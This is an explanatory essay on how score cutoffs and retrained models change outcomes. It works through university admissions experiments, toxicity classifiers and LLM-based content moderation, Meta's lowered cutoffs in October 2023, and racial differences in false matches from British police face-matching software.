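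About 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Applicants in higher score deciles got in more often. This would happen even if no officer looked at the score, because the models predict officers' decisions from much of the same material that officers read.

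The university did not apply a score cutoff at any stage. An applicant who received a 6 from one model and an 8 from the other would go to human readers whichever model was used, and the readers' judgment could outweigh the score. A cutoff at 7 would have ended the application under the first model and let it continue under the second.

### How large an effect the experiment allows

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only 4.0% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so at the top of the interval, showing officers the higher score would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter.

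Many of these applicants had little chance of admission whichever score the officers saw, which could hide an effect. So Lee and colleagues looked separately at 3,561 applicants whom at least one model put in the top fifth and on whom the models disagreed. About 9% of them were admitted. The average effect was around half a percentage point, again indistinguishable from zero, but the smaller sample raised the standard error to about one point.

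If officers leaned on the score, a bigger gap between the two scores should make a bigger difference. Lee and colleagues report that the effects have no consistent direction as the gap grows. Part of that inconsistency comes from an error in their results table, which reverses the sign of the effect at each gap size for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. At a gap of three deciles, for example, it lists an effect of −3.74 points, although 5.31% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 1.57% when they saw the lower. The overall figure of 0.42 has the right sign. Correcting the others and combining the two directions gives:

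| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | −0.5 points | 0.5 |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | +1.3 points | 0.7 |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | +2.4 points | 0.7 |
| 4 to 6 deciles | 1,782 | −0.7 points | 0.8 |

The first three rows suggest that officers gave the score some weight, but the last row doesn't fit that pattern. The effect across all gaps of two to six deciles is about 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4, raising the admission rate from 3.1% to 4.2%. Grouping the data after seeing the results makes this estimate look more certain than it is. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that the score didn't decide who got in than that officers ignored it.

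Lee and colleagues point out that even a true effect of zero could mean either that admissions officers pay little attention to the score or that they use it but treat modest differences as noise. If a university gave the score more weight, only the habit of treating modest differences as noise would protect applicants from small errors in it.

The study also covered only one university, which had told its experienced readers to treat the score as a rough signal. Lee and colleagues contrast these readers with people in laboratory studies, who anchor on the number they see when under time pressure. The experiment varied only the model. Two officers could still reach different decisions on the same file, so a small effect from the score doesn't make the whole process consistent.

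### If only the top tenth had advanced

Suppose the university had sent only the top-scoring 10% of applicants to its officers and rejected everyone else. Each model would have advanced about 1,950 people. If the two scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.75, about 49% of the people on one model's list would be missing from the other's. Roughly 1,900 people, nearly a tenth of all applicants, would be on only one list, and whether their applications continued would depend on which model the university used.

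The formula for disagreement between two runs gives a similar answer. If each score is a shared part plus independent error, a correlation of 0.75 means the error has half the standard deviation of the score. The formula predicts that about 9% of applicants would get different outcomes.

Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, but the experiment's counts allow a partial check. With normally distributed scores and a cutoff at the top fifth, 40% of one model's picks would be missing from the other's. In the experiment, the models disagreed on the deciles of 3,561 applicants whom at least one model put in the top fifth. About 1,880 of these applicants had scores at least two deciles apart, so only one model could have put them in its top fifth. They make up 24% of each model's top fifth. The rest had scores one decile apart. If the models placed all of them on opposite sides of the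 line between the eighth and ninth deciles, the share of picks missing from the other model's top fifth would be 46%. The true share is therefore between 24% and 46%, a range that includes the predicted 40%. Lee and colleagues also found that the models disagreed least at the two extremes of the scale, as would be expected with normally distributed scores.

The admissions officers considered some of the affected applicants strong. The published admission rates imply that the university admitted about 130 of those 1,880, out of some 1,060 admitted from the whole pool. With a cutoff at the top fifth, at least one in eight of the students it admitted would have advanced under one model but not the other.

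### A thousand versions of one ranking

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, compared many more models. Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained 1,000 models on random resamples of 44,293 past applications to a selective, engineering-focused university. Each model then ranked the 15,540 applicants of the 2022–23 cycle, and the top fifth of each ranking formed the pool whose applications the admissions office would want to read first.

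The researchers counted an applicant's result as consistent if at least 97.5% of the models agreed on it. Only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, 60% were consistently outside it, and the other 31% had results that depended on the model. More than half of any one model's top fifth therefore came from that 31%. Removing data on race, as a 2023 Supreme Court ruling required, reduced the share of applicants consistently in the top fifth to 5% and raised the share whose results depended on the model to 42%.

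The study also sorted applicants by their highest level of mathematics and then by test scores. This rule produces the same list every time, so its flip rate is zero, but the university admitted or waitlisted only 37% of the list's top fifth, compared with 47% of the model's. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was trained on the university's own past decisions, but it shows that removing flips can reduce accuracy.

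These rankings only set the order of reading. Lee, Harvey and colleagues argue that the order still matters because officers fill the class as they go, so a strong applicant whose file they read late may find no places left. They base this on conversations with the admissions office and did not measure the effect. The later field experiment is a partial test because officers could use the score they saw to choose what to read first. Any advantage from an early reading should therefore be part of the 0.42 points.

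### Limited places and a moving cutoff

A university that ranks applicants by score and has a fixed number of places has a cutoff even if nobody sets one. If it has 1,000 places, the cutoff is the score of the 1,000th person on the list, which depends on who else applies.

How far it moves by chance depends mostly on the size of the pool. If the programme admits a share p of its n applicants, the cutoff varies from one random pool to the next with a standard deviation of about

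√(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ f(c)

where f(c) is the density at the cutoff. In the opening example, with 100,000 applicants, a mean of 500 and a cutoff of 600, that is only about half a point. A small programme with 100 applicants from the same population and the same admission rate would see its cutoff move by about 15 points, which is more than the 10-point score error in that example. For someone near the line, luck in who else applies would matter more than noise in their own score.

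That kind of change isn't a flip, because the applicant's score may be accurate. But someone with an accurate score can also lose a place because of an error in another applicant's score, since each wrongful acceptance displaces somebody.

Many admissions processes are more complicated than a single ranked list. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, use two measures of how sensitive a process is to its applicant pool. "Instability" is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one more person applies. "Variability" is defined for processes where a newcomer changes at most one decision. It is the number of different people who could lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is.

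In a single ranked list, instability and variability are both 1, because a strong newcomer always displaces the last person admitted. If a school gives half its places for English scores and half for mathematics, variability is 2, because a newcomer who is good at English displaces a different person than a newcomer who is good at mathematics. Instability can be higher when applicants complement each other. In one of the paper's examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but runs short of cellists, so it fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies and gets in, the department can also take a violinist it had rejected, and two bassists lose their places, so one application changes three other decisions.

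Dong and colleagues prove that no model that compares each applicant with a fixed cutoff can reproduce an admissions process with limited places. Ranking the applicants and admitting as many as there are places works only if the actual process also uses a single ranked list.

The researchers tested the idea on applications to 199 New York City high school programmes in 2021 and 2022. The programmes publish their rules, so the researchers could simulate the correct decisions for any pool of applicants while keeping the rules the same. They trained models on the 2021 outcomes, then gradually replaced the 2021 applicants in the pool with those from 2022. Accuracy fell only slightly for programmes with one ranked list, but it fell more for programmes that combine several lists. It fell even for the 2021 applicants who were still in the pool, because the new applicants had changed who should get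 a place under the rules.

By design, the test excluded other difficulties, such as changes in the rules. A selective university that wants a balanced class and can't write its rules down is probably harder to predict. Its past decisions also reflect past applicant pools, so a model trained on them already has some error before anyone retrains it.

### Universities that let a ranking decide

Denmark's central admissions system gives places by ranking alone. It ranks applicants by their school grades, and applicants can choose to compete in a second ranking based on human assessment as well. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used past students whose results were known to simulate a model choosing whom to turn away under a national policy that cuts university intake by 10%. Among students admitted on grades,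 the graduation rate of the tenth ranked lowest by the models was at least 9.8 percentage points lower than that of the tenth ranked lowest by grades.

That is a valid argument for using a model, since ranking by grades also produces errors. But the study's models had similar overall accuracy. They ranked a random graduate above a random non-graduate 67.4% to 69.6% of the time, and retraining them from a different random start hardly changed those figures. As the American experiment illustrates, models this close in overall accuracy can still disagree about who belongs in the bottom tenth. Under an automatic 10% cut, some applicants' places would depend on which model the university used.

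The University of Texas at Austin came closer to using a model in this way. According to Lee, Harvey and colleagues, a tool called GRADE scored its graduate applicants, and staff spent most of their time on applicants whose scores were uncertain. Staff were still supposed to validate the very high and very low scores, but this quick check gave low-scoring applicants less protection than a full reading. The university dropped GRADE in 2020 after widespread concern that it was reinforcing past biases.

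None of these studies documents a university that rejects applicants automatically on an AI score.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech uses AI scores on application essays but leaves admission decisions to its staff. It received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, each with four short essays. Two people used to score every essay, but in the cycle that opened in August 2025, a language model replaced one of them. The university spent three years developing the model, which learned from past essays and the scoring guide. Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrollment there, told Fortune (2025) that several other colleges were interested but wary of a backlash.

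According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Under the old system, a third person stepped in when two human scores differed by more than four points.

The tighter limit should catch more disagreements. Suppose that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that readers give whole-number scores. About 3% of score pairs would then differ by more than four points, and about 24% by more than two. Even so, the average number of human readings per essay would fall from about 2.03 to 1.24. The actual saving depends on how closely the model's scores match those of human readers.

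The two-point limit is also a cutoff, because a second person reads an essay only when the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. If the human gives an essay 8, an AI score of 5 leads to another reading, but a 6 does not. A one-point error in the AI score can therefore determine whether an applicant gets another reading, although it doesn't directly determine admission.

The rule also calls for a second person when the first person and the model disagree, regardless of how close the applicant is to the admission line. If an applicant is on the edge of admission and the person and the model both give the essay a 7, no second person reads it, even though a 9 from that reader could change the outcome. If an applicant with very weak grades gets a 4 and an 8, a second person reads the essay even though no essay score could get that applicant in. Texas's low-confidence check on school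 essays has the same limitation.

As in Texas, agreement between a person and a model doesn't prove that the score is right, because both could make the same mistake, such as rewarding polished style over substance.

Under a rule based on the admission decision, an essay would get another reading when a plausible change in its score could change the outcome. Virginia Tech could apply this rule only late in the process, after officers had read enough applications to see roughly where the admission line would fall.

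## Content moderation under retrained models and moved cutoffs

Twitter's users posted 375 million public tweets on one day in September 2022. No platform of that size could have staff read everything, so software gives each post a score, often an estimated probability that the post breaks a rule. The platform then compares that score with its cutoffs to decide what happens to the post.

### How a score becomes a removal

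Platforms commonly use at least two cutoffs. They automatically remove posts that score above the higher one. If a post scores between the two, the platform shows it to fewer people or queues it for a human moderator. Posts that score below the lower cutoff stay up.

Where the cutoffs belong depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compares three options for a comment that has probability p of being toxic. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed violation. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Asking a human costs the same whatever p is. Without human review, the two automatic options cost the same when

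p = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the cutoff for removal should be 80%. If a human review is also an option and is half as bad as a missed violation, review is the best option for scores between 50% and 87.5%, and those become the two cutoffs. A small score error near 50% can then determine whether anyone looks at the post, and one near 87.5% can determine whether a person looks at it before it comes down.

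Yadav takes p to be the share of human raters who would call the comment toxic. An error-free score of 50% then means raters are evenly split, so neither outcome is plainly a mistake.

Automatic removal works badly when violations are rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. Even with the best available classifier for each of eight languages, no cutoff caught most of the hateful tweets without also catching a lot of other speech. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which implies that only about one in 22 tweets in that range was hateful. Much of the rest was merely offensive, such as swearing that didn't target a protected group.

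That makes the score far more useful for ordering a review queue than for removing posts. But moderators can read only a limited number of posts a day, so the queue has a moving cutoff, like a university with a fixed number of places. In a simulation using Twitter's reported staffing, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewers working from the top of the queue would prevent only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets.

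### Training the same toxicity model forty times

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much moderation decisions depend on randomness in training. They started from the most accurate of eight popular toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They then trained the same kind of model 40 times on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups, many of them hateful without using slurs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples.

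The researchers kept 35 of the 40 models and discarded five whose training error was too high. Test accuracy across all 40 ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another. They did the same with a second type of model, trained 20 times on online comments from the Jigsaw datasets, and kept 16. Both groups of models then classified statements from four datasets as toxic or not.

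| | 35 models trained on ToxiGen | 16 models trained on Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Statements on which at least two models disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 8.3% | 6.9% |

These figures don't show what share of posts on a real platform would get a different decision, because the test datasets were built to be difficult. On three of the four, the original classifier was right only 58% to 68% of the time. But the models also disagreed on more ordinary text. On a large set of Wikipedia comments, of which fewer than 8% were toxic, the 40 ToxiGen models produced at least one conflict on 26.5% of comments. The 20 Jigsaw models, whose training data included those comments, conflicted on only 4.7%. Models seem to conflict much less on familiar material, but that helps little on a platform where slang and topics keep changing.

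The models also disagreed more often on statements about some groups than others. At least two ToxiGen models disagreed on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements attacking women or men. The gaps were wider with the Jigsaw models, where the rate for racist statements was reported as more than twice that for misogynist and misandrist ones. Elsewhere the paper gives rates of 38% and 20%, which is slightly less than twice. Gomez and colleagues call these differences discrimination. A group's rate could be higher because statements about it are more often near the cutoff, or because the models' scores for those statements vary more from seed to seed. The experiment recorded only yes-or-no decisions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different fixes.

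Gomez and colleagues compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people on two datasets labeled by multiple annotators. The models disagreed more on statements that had divided the annotators, even though they had not been given that information. But they also disagreed on statements where the annotators were unanimous, which makes the models' disagreement harder to accept. The evidence for this second finding is stronger in the Wikipedia comments, each of which had at least eight annotators, than in the other dataset, where some statements had only one annotator and so could not show any human disagreement.

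### Why one experiment gives both 34% and 8%

The first row of the table, which Gomez and colleagues call "arbitrariness", counts the statements on which at least one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest. The second, pairwise disagreement, is the chance that two randomly chosen models decide a statement differently, averaged over all statements.

Adding models raises the first figure but has no systematic effect on the second. Suppose that a share q of all possible retrained models would call a statement toxic. The chance that two of them disagree is 2q(1 − q), however many the researcher trains. The chance that a sample of M models contains at least one conflict is

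1 − q^M − (1 − q)^M

which grows towards 100% as M increases, unless all possible models agree.

| Share of possible models that call the statement toxic | Two models | 16 models | 35 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| 2% | 4% | 28% | 51% | 87% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 97% | nearly 100% |

With only two models, the measures are identical. If Gomez and colleagues had trained just two ToxiGen models, they would have expected conflicts on about 8% of statements. With several hundred models, the figure would probably have been well above 34%. Some of the gap between the ToxiGen and Jigsaw models must also come from comparing 35 models with 16.

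By the paper's calculation, a typical contested statement splits the models 86% to 14%, or about 30 to 5. Its comparison of the models to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases therefore overstates the result. If every contested statement were a fair coin flip, two models would disagree on 17% of all statements, about twice the measured rate.

For a platform that replaces one model with another, pairwise disagreement is the more useful number, because it is the share of posts whose outcome would change. Arbitrariness is better suited to someone whose post was removed and who wants to know whether an equally good model could have left it up.

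### The same figures in a study of reoffending

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* reaches a much less worrying conclusion from very similar numbers. The study examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison after release. The researchers built 78 simple scoring models with about the same accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

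That is pairwise disagreement of 9% and arbitrariness of about 30% in the toxicity experiment's terms. Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant", while the recidivism study calls multiplicity limited.

The difference is mostly in what each paper compares its results with. Gomez and colleagues use the ideal that a rule should treat the same post the same way every time. The recidivism study uses a worst case that it derives mathematically. Even models that are often wrong agree with one another if they are wrong about the same people. They disagree most when their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible. With many models that are each wrong on a share L of cases, pairwise disagreement can't exceed about 2L(1 − L). The study's comparable models were wrong on roughly 35% of the test cases, so two of them could have disagreed on about 46% of people, but they actually disagreed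 on 9%.

The toxicity models also disagreed far less than their error rates made possible. On the ToxiGen test data they were wrong about 15% of the time, which would allow disagreement of about 26%, but the measured figure was 6.8%. This reflects well on the models, though it doesn't help someone whose post is flagged by one model when another would have let it through.

Unlike the toxicity experiment, the recidivism study recorded how far each person's score was from the cutoff. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff. Their predictions for people far from it were almost perfectly consistent, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person. The researchers suggest that their extra requirements for the models may have helped, such as the rule that a worse record could never lower anyone's score.

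To settle the remaining conflicts, they propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average of their ordinary models, this raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2%. False positives fell from 43% to 28%, but false negatives rose from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who did and didn't return to prison, barely changed. A higher cutoff would therefore probably have achieved much of the same gain, because most people don't return.

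A platform could copy this rule by removing a post only if every version of its model flagged it. This would protect users from removals that depend on which version happened to be in use, but more abuse would stay up and harm other people.

### Current language models on the same posts

Large language models can read a platform's written rules and apply them without special training. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers labelled by hand. One set was a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 of which broke the rules. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

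| Model | Posts flagged | Flagged posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 | 38 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 | 43 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51 | 16 |

All four models caught far more violations than Bluesky's own system, which found about 12% of them but raised no false alarms. The number of harmless posts the models flagged ranged from about 15 to 35, while the number of violations they caught varied much less.

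Majumdar and colleagues also varied the instructions, from a bare list of labels to the full policy with its reasons and detailed rules. Gemma 4 made the same decision under all four versions for 95% of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%, which they describe as largely stable. But the other 5% for Gemma 4 is about 50 posts in 1,000, more than the 43 it flagged with the full instructions. When nearly every post is harmless, a model can look very stable overall even if many of its removals depend on the wording of the prompt.

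Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. The models in this test gave a label and no score, so the wording of the instructions partly determined which posts were flagged, as a numerical cutoff would in a model that gives scores. A platform that rewrites its prompt may be changing its effective cutoff without realising it.

Some of the disagreement was about what the rules meant. Gemma 4 often labelled posts rude that Qwen3.5 labelled safe. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. Human moderators could have the same argument, and more precise scoring wouldn't settle it. Reddit moderators also disagree about difficult cases, and *The Gray Area* (2026) finds that a language model meant to match their decisions still tends to miss subtle trolling and other borderline behaviour.

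Older models also differ both in how strict they are overall and in how they judge individual comments. *Moderating Harm* (2025) gave three models the same 5,080 YouTube comments. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 87.5% of the harmful ones, but 23% of the comments it flagged were harmless. Claude 3 Opus caught 72%, and only 8% of the comments it flagged were harmless. One would expect roughly the same pattern from a single model whose cutoff was raised from low to high.

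*LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of hate speech moderation across cultures, compared groups of three models on 171 hand-picked examples. Three copies of the same model agreed unanimously on 82% to 84% of the examples, and three different models on 78%. These figures imply pairwise disagreement of 11% to 12% for the copies and 15% for the different models, so most of the disagreement arose without any change of model. Agreement was also a poor sign of correctness, since unanimous answers were right 72% to 75% of the time, hardly better than the models' average of 71% to 74%.

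A platform can't carry its cutoff from one system to another, even when both report scores on the same scale. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They inferred from the results that Mistral's moderation service flagged sentences scoring above 0.629, while OpenAI's cutoff was about 0.40. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 on average with Mistral and 0.417 with OpenAI. For friendly sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's average was 0.957 and GPT-4o's was 0.000. No choice of cutoff would reconcile these systems, because the gap comes from how differently they treated the mention of a group, rather than from small errors near a cutoff.

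Yadav's comparison covers 14 newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini 3 and Grok, but only 56 comments. Depending on the model, a random toxic comment ranked above a random non-toxic one 84% to 90.5% of the time. A cheap commercial classifier did so 83% of the time, and only the best of the 14 models was clearly better than that. With so few comments, the comparison could easily miss real differences. Calibration also varied. The average gap between score and outcome ranged from about 5 to 19 percentage points across the models, so an 80% cutoff would be stricter in some than in others.

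When Yadav ran the cheap classifier repeatedly on the same comment, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.009, so repeat runs would reverse outcomes only for comments very close to the cutoff. Its confidence was less trustworthy, because when it reported a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of human raters agreed on average. It gave 96% to one sarcastic comment that 30% of raters had called toxic.

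A platform that sends only near-cutoff posts to moderators would never send them that comment. Across more than 140,000 comments, the distance between the classifier's score and 50% had almost no relation to how much people disagreed. Yadav predicted disagreement better by asking the classifier several narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and counting how many of the answers were uncertain. But the original score was better at identifying the automatic decisions most likely to be serious mistakes. A platform therefore has to decide whether its moderators are there to prevent serious mistakes or to judge contested speech.

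### Meta's lower cutoffs in October 2023

Retraining a model changes outcomes by accident, but a platform can also change them deliberately by moving its cutoffs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the cutoffs for several of its classifiers in October 2023, after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Meta had required 80% certainty from its software before acting on hostile comments, and that it had lowered the requirement to 40% in several countries and 25% for the Palestinian territories.

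If the scores were calibrated, the cost formula implies that an 80% cutoff makes sense when a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, a 40% cutoff when it is two-thirds as bad, and a 25% cutoff when it is one-third as bad. Under the same assumption, the chance that a comment exactly at the cutoff broke no rule rose from 20% to 60% when the cutoff dropped to 40%, and to 75% in the Palestinian territories, where it dropped to 25%. A comment with a score of 30% would have stayed up in a country with a 40% cutoff, but Meta would have acted on the same words from Gaza or the West Bank.

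These changes were deliberate, but the lower cutoff probably also increased the number of flips due to score error, because most comments are harmless and scores are usually more crowded at the low end. Tonneau and colleagues found that public hate speech classifiers performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. If Meta's had the same weakness, its scores may have been poorly calibrated in Arabic, so that a score of 25% did not mean a 25% chance of a violation.

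Meta explained the change to the Oversight Board, the body it created to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta was responding to an exceptional surge in violent and graphic content and chose to put safety first. A lower cutoff made Meta less likely to miss violations when there weren't enough people to review them. Both reasons fit the formula, since a crisis could make a missed violation more harmful and a human review harder to get. The changes also affected classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to an Oversight Board announcement.

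The Board found that the lower cutoffs also made Meta more likely to remove posts that broke no rule. Its case concerned an Instagram video from November 2023 that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, with dead and injured people, including children. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not tell whether any organs were visible, and that even if they were, the video should have stayed up with a warning because its author was raising awareness. Meta then restored the post. The Board agreed with restoring the video but objected to Meta keeping it out of recommendations.

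The case is limited evidence about the effect of the lower cutoff, because the video might have come down under the old one too. When the person who posted it appealed, Meta's system rejected the appeal automatically because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. The error seems to have come from a classifier that assigned high confidence to a borderline image without accounting for why someone had posted it. Sending only near-cutoff posts to human reviewers wouldn't have caught it.

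An appeal against the automatic rejection is of little use if it goes to the same classifiers, or to ones with similar training, because they are likely to repeat the original mistake.

When specialist staff decided that a video broke certain rules, Meta added it to a bank, and its matching system automatically removed every copy. One wrong decision could therefore remove a great many posts. Meta limited the consequences by withholding the penalties that normally count towards suspending an account. The Board welcomed this but said it didn't do enough to protect people documenting possible human rights abuses.

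Meta had described the new cutoffs as temporary, but by 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack, it had not restored the old ones. In response to the ruling, PBS reported, Meta said it would provide no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would move in the opposite direction and require more confidence for automated removals. How many wrongful removals that prevents, and how many more violations stay up, depends on how many posts score between the old and new cutoffs.

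### What outsiders can't see

People outside a platform can sometimes see that a post is gone, but they can rarely tell why. Tonneau and colleagues looked up the tweets they had collected again after five months and found that about 20% of the hateful ones had disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own tweets. Twitter was certainly responsible only for the 8.6% that disappeared because it had suspended the account, and even for those the researchers couldn't see a score or a cutoff.

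Decisions to leave posts up can be just as hard to explain. *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), another Oversight Board ruling, concerned three Facebook posts containing a phrase that some people hear as a call for Palestinian rights and others as a call to destroy Israel. Four people reported one of them, a comment with about 3,000 views. Meta closed the reports because its software didn't give them enough priority for a human to review them within 48 hours. Another post had about 8 million views and reports from 937 people, and human moderators reviewed some of those reports. The Board agreed that all three posts could stay up. Still, a priority score had determined whether a person read the complaints, and users couldn't tell how close theirs had come to being reviewed.

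In the same decision, the Board worried that Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study public posts, before its replacement had proved adequate. Better access to posts would help, but it wouldn't reveal the scores that classifiers gave those posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but those figures can't show how easily retraining the model could change its decisions. Suppose two platforms each report that 5% of their removals are mistakes. On the first, nearly every removed post scored far above the cutoff, so a retrained model would remove almost all the same posts. On the second, most removed posts scored only just above it, so a retrained model could reverse many of the removals.

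Outsiders don't know the density at each cutoff, meaning how many posts score close to it, so they can't estimate how many outcomes would change after a retraining or a five-point move in the cutoff. Gomez and colleagues point out that even full access to the deployed model wouldn't show which decisions another seed would have reversed, because that requires comparing it with other models. Whenever a platform updates a classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same day's posts and publish the share on which they disagree, along with the number of posts within a few points of each cutoff.

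## Police face matching at two cutoffs

Platforms rarely let outsiders see what a different cutoff would do. A laboratory measured this for the face-matching software that British police use, and police tried a higher cutoff for about a month in 2024.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's results. An officer submits a "probe" image of an unknown person, usually from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Cognitec's software scores the probe's similarity to the stored photographs and returns the highest-scoring faces above the cutoff. A trained operator then compares those faces with the probe by eye. If the operator accepts a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting.

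The person in the probe photograph may never have been arrested, but some photograph in the database will still be the closest match. Without a cutoff, a search for that person would always return strangers. A false positive shows the police a stranger's photograph, and a false negative leaves the right photograph off the list.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it didn't.

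With no cutoff, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that photograph was in the database. The table shows how the cutoff affects these searches and searches for people who were not in the database. The false positive columns give the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one stranger, by the group of the person in the probe photograph.

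| Cutoff | True matches returned | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a cutoff of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for White subjects. At 0.75 it was 10 times as high, and at 0.70 about four times. The gap in percentage points grew as the cutoff fell, from about 5 to 21 to 39. A police force that cared only about the ratio would prefer 0.70 to 0.80, even though at 0.70 half of its searches for Black people who were not in the database would return a stranger.

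The estimate that the Black rate is 140 times the White rate is also uncertain. The White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if one person accounted for all of the group's false positives. The Black rate of 5.5% has a standard error of 1.5%, so there is little doubt that it is higher than the White rate. The rate for Black subjects also differs greatly between women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

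A cutoff of 0.90 removed the false positives but created a racial gap in missed matches. The software returned 98% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Missed matches burden different people than false positives do, because they may help a suspect avoid the police and leave a victim's case unsolved.

### Why a cutoff in the tail magnifies group differences

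A search for someone who isn't in the database produces a false positive when the most similar stranger scores above the cutoff. Suppose these top scores follow normal curves with the same spread in two groups, but Group B's average is somewhat higher than Group A's. The table shows how often each group's top scores exceed cutoffs set at different distances above Group A's average.

| Cutoff above Group A's average | Group A | Group B, 0.1 standard deviations higher | Group B, 0.5 higher | Group B, 1.25 higher |
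|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 54% | 69% | 89% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 31% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.62% | 4.0% |

When Group B's average score is 1.25 standard deviations above Group A's, Group B's rate is less than twice Group A's if the cutoff is at Group A's average, but about 30 times as high if the cutoff is three standard deviations above that average. Far out in the tail, very few scores are above the cutoff and many more are just below it, so raising all the scores a little pushes far more across than were already there.

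On the same assumptions, false positive rates of 0.04% and 5.5% at the 0.80 cutoff imply a difference of about 1.75 standard deviations between White and Black subjects, equivalent to roughly 12 centimetres in men's heights. The rates at 0.75 and 0.70 are based on many more false positives, and both cutoffs imply a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. If 1.25 is closer to the true difference, the White rate at 0.80 should be around 0.2%, and the Black rate would be about 25 times as high.

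Interpolation, which does not use the normal curve, also shows the difference. Black subjects would need a cutoff of about 0.78 to have the same false positive rate as White subjects at 0.70.

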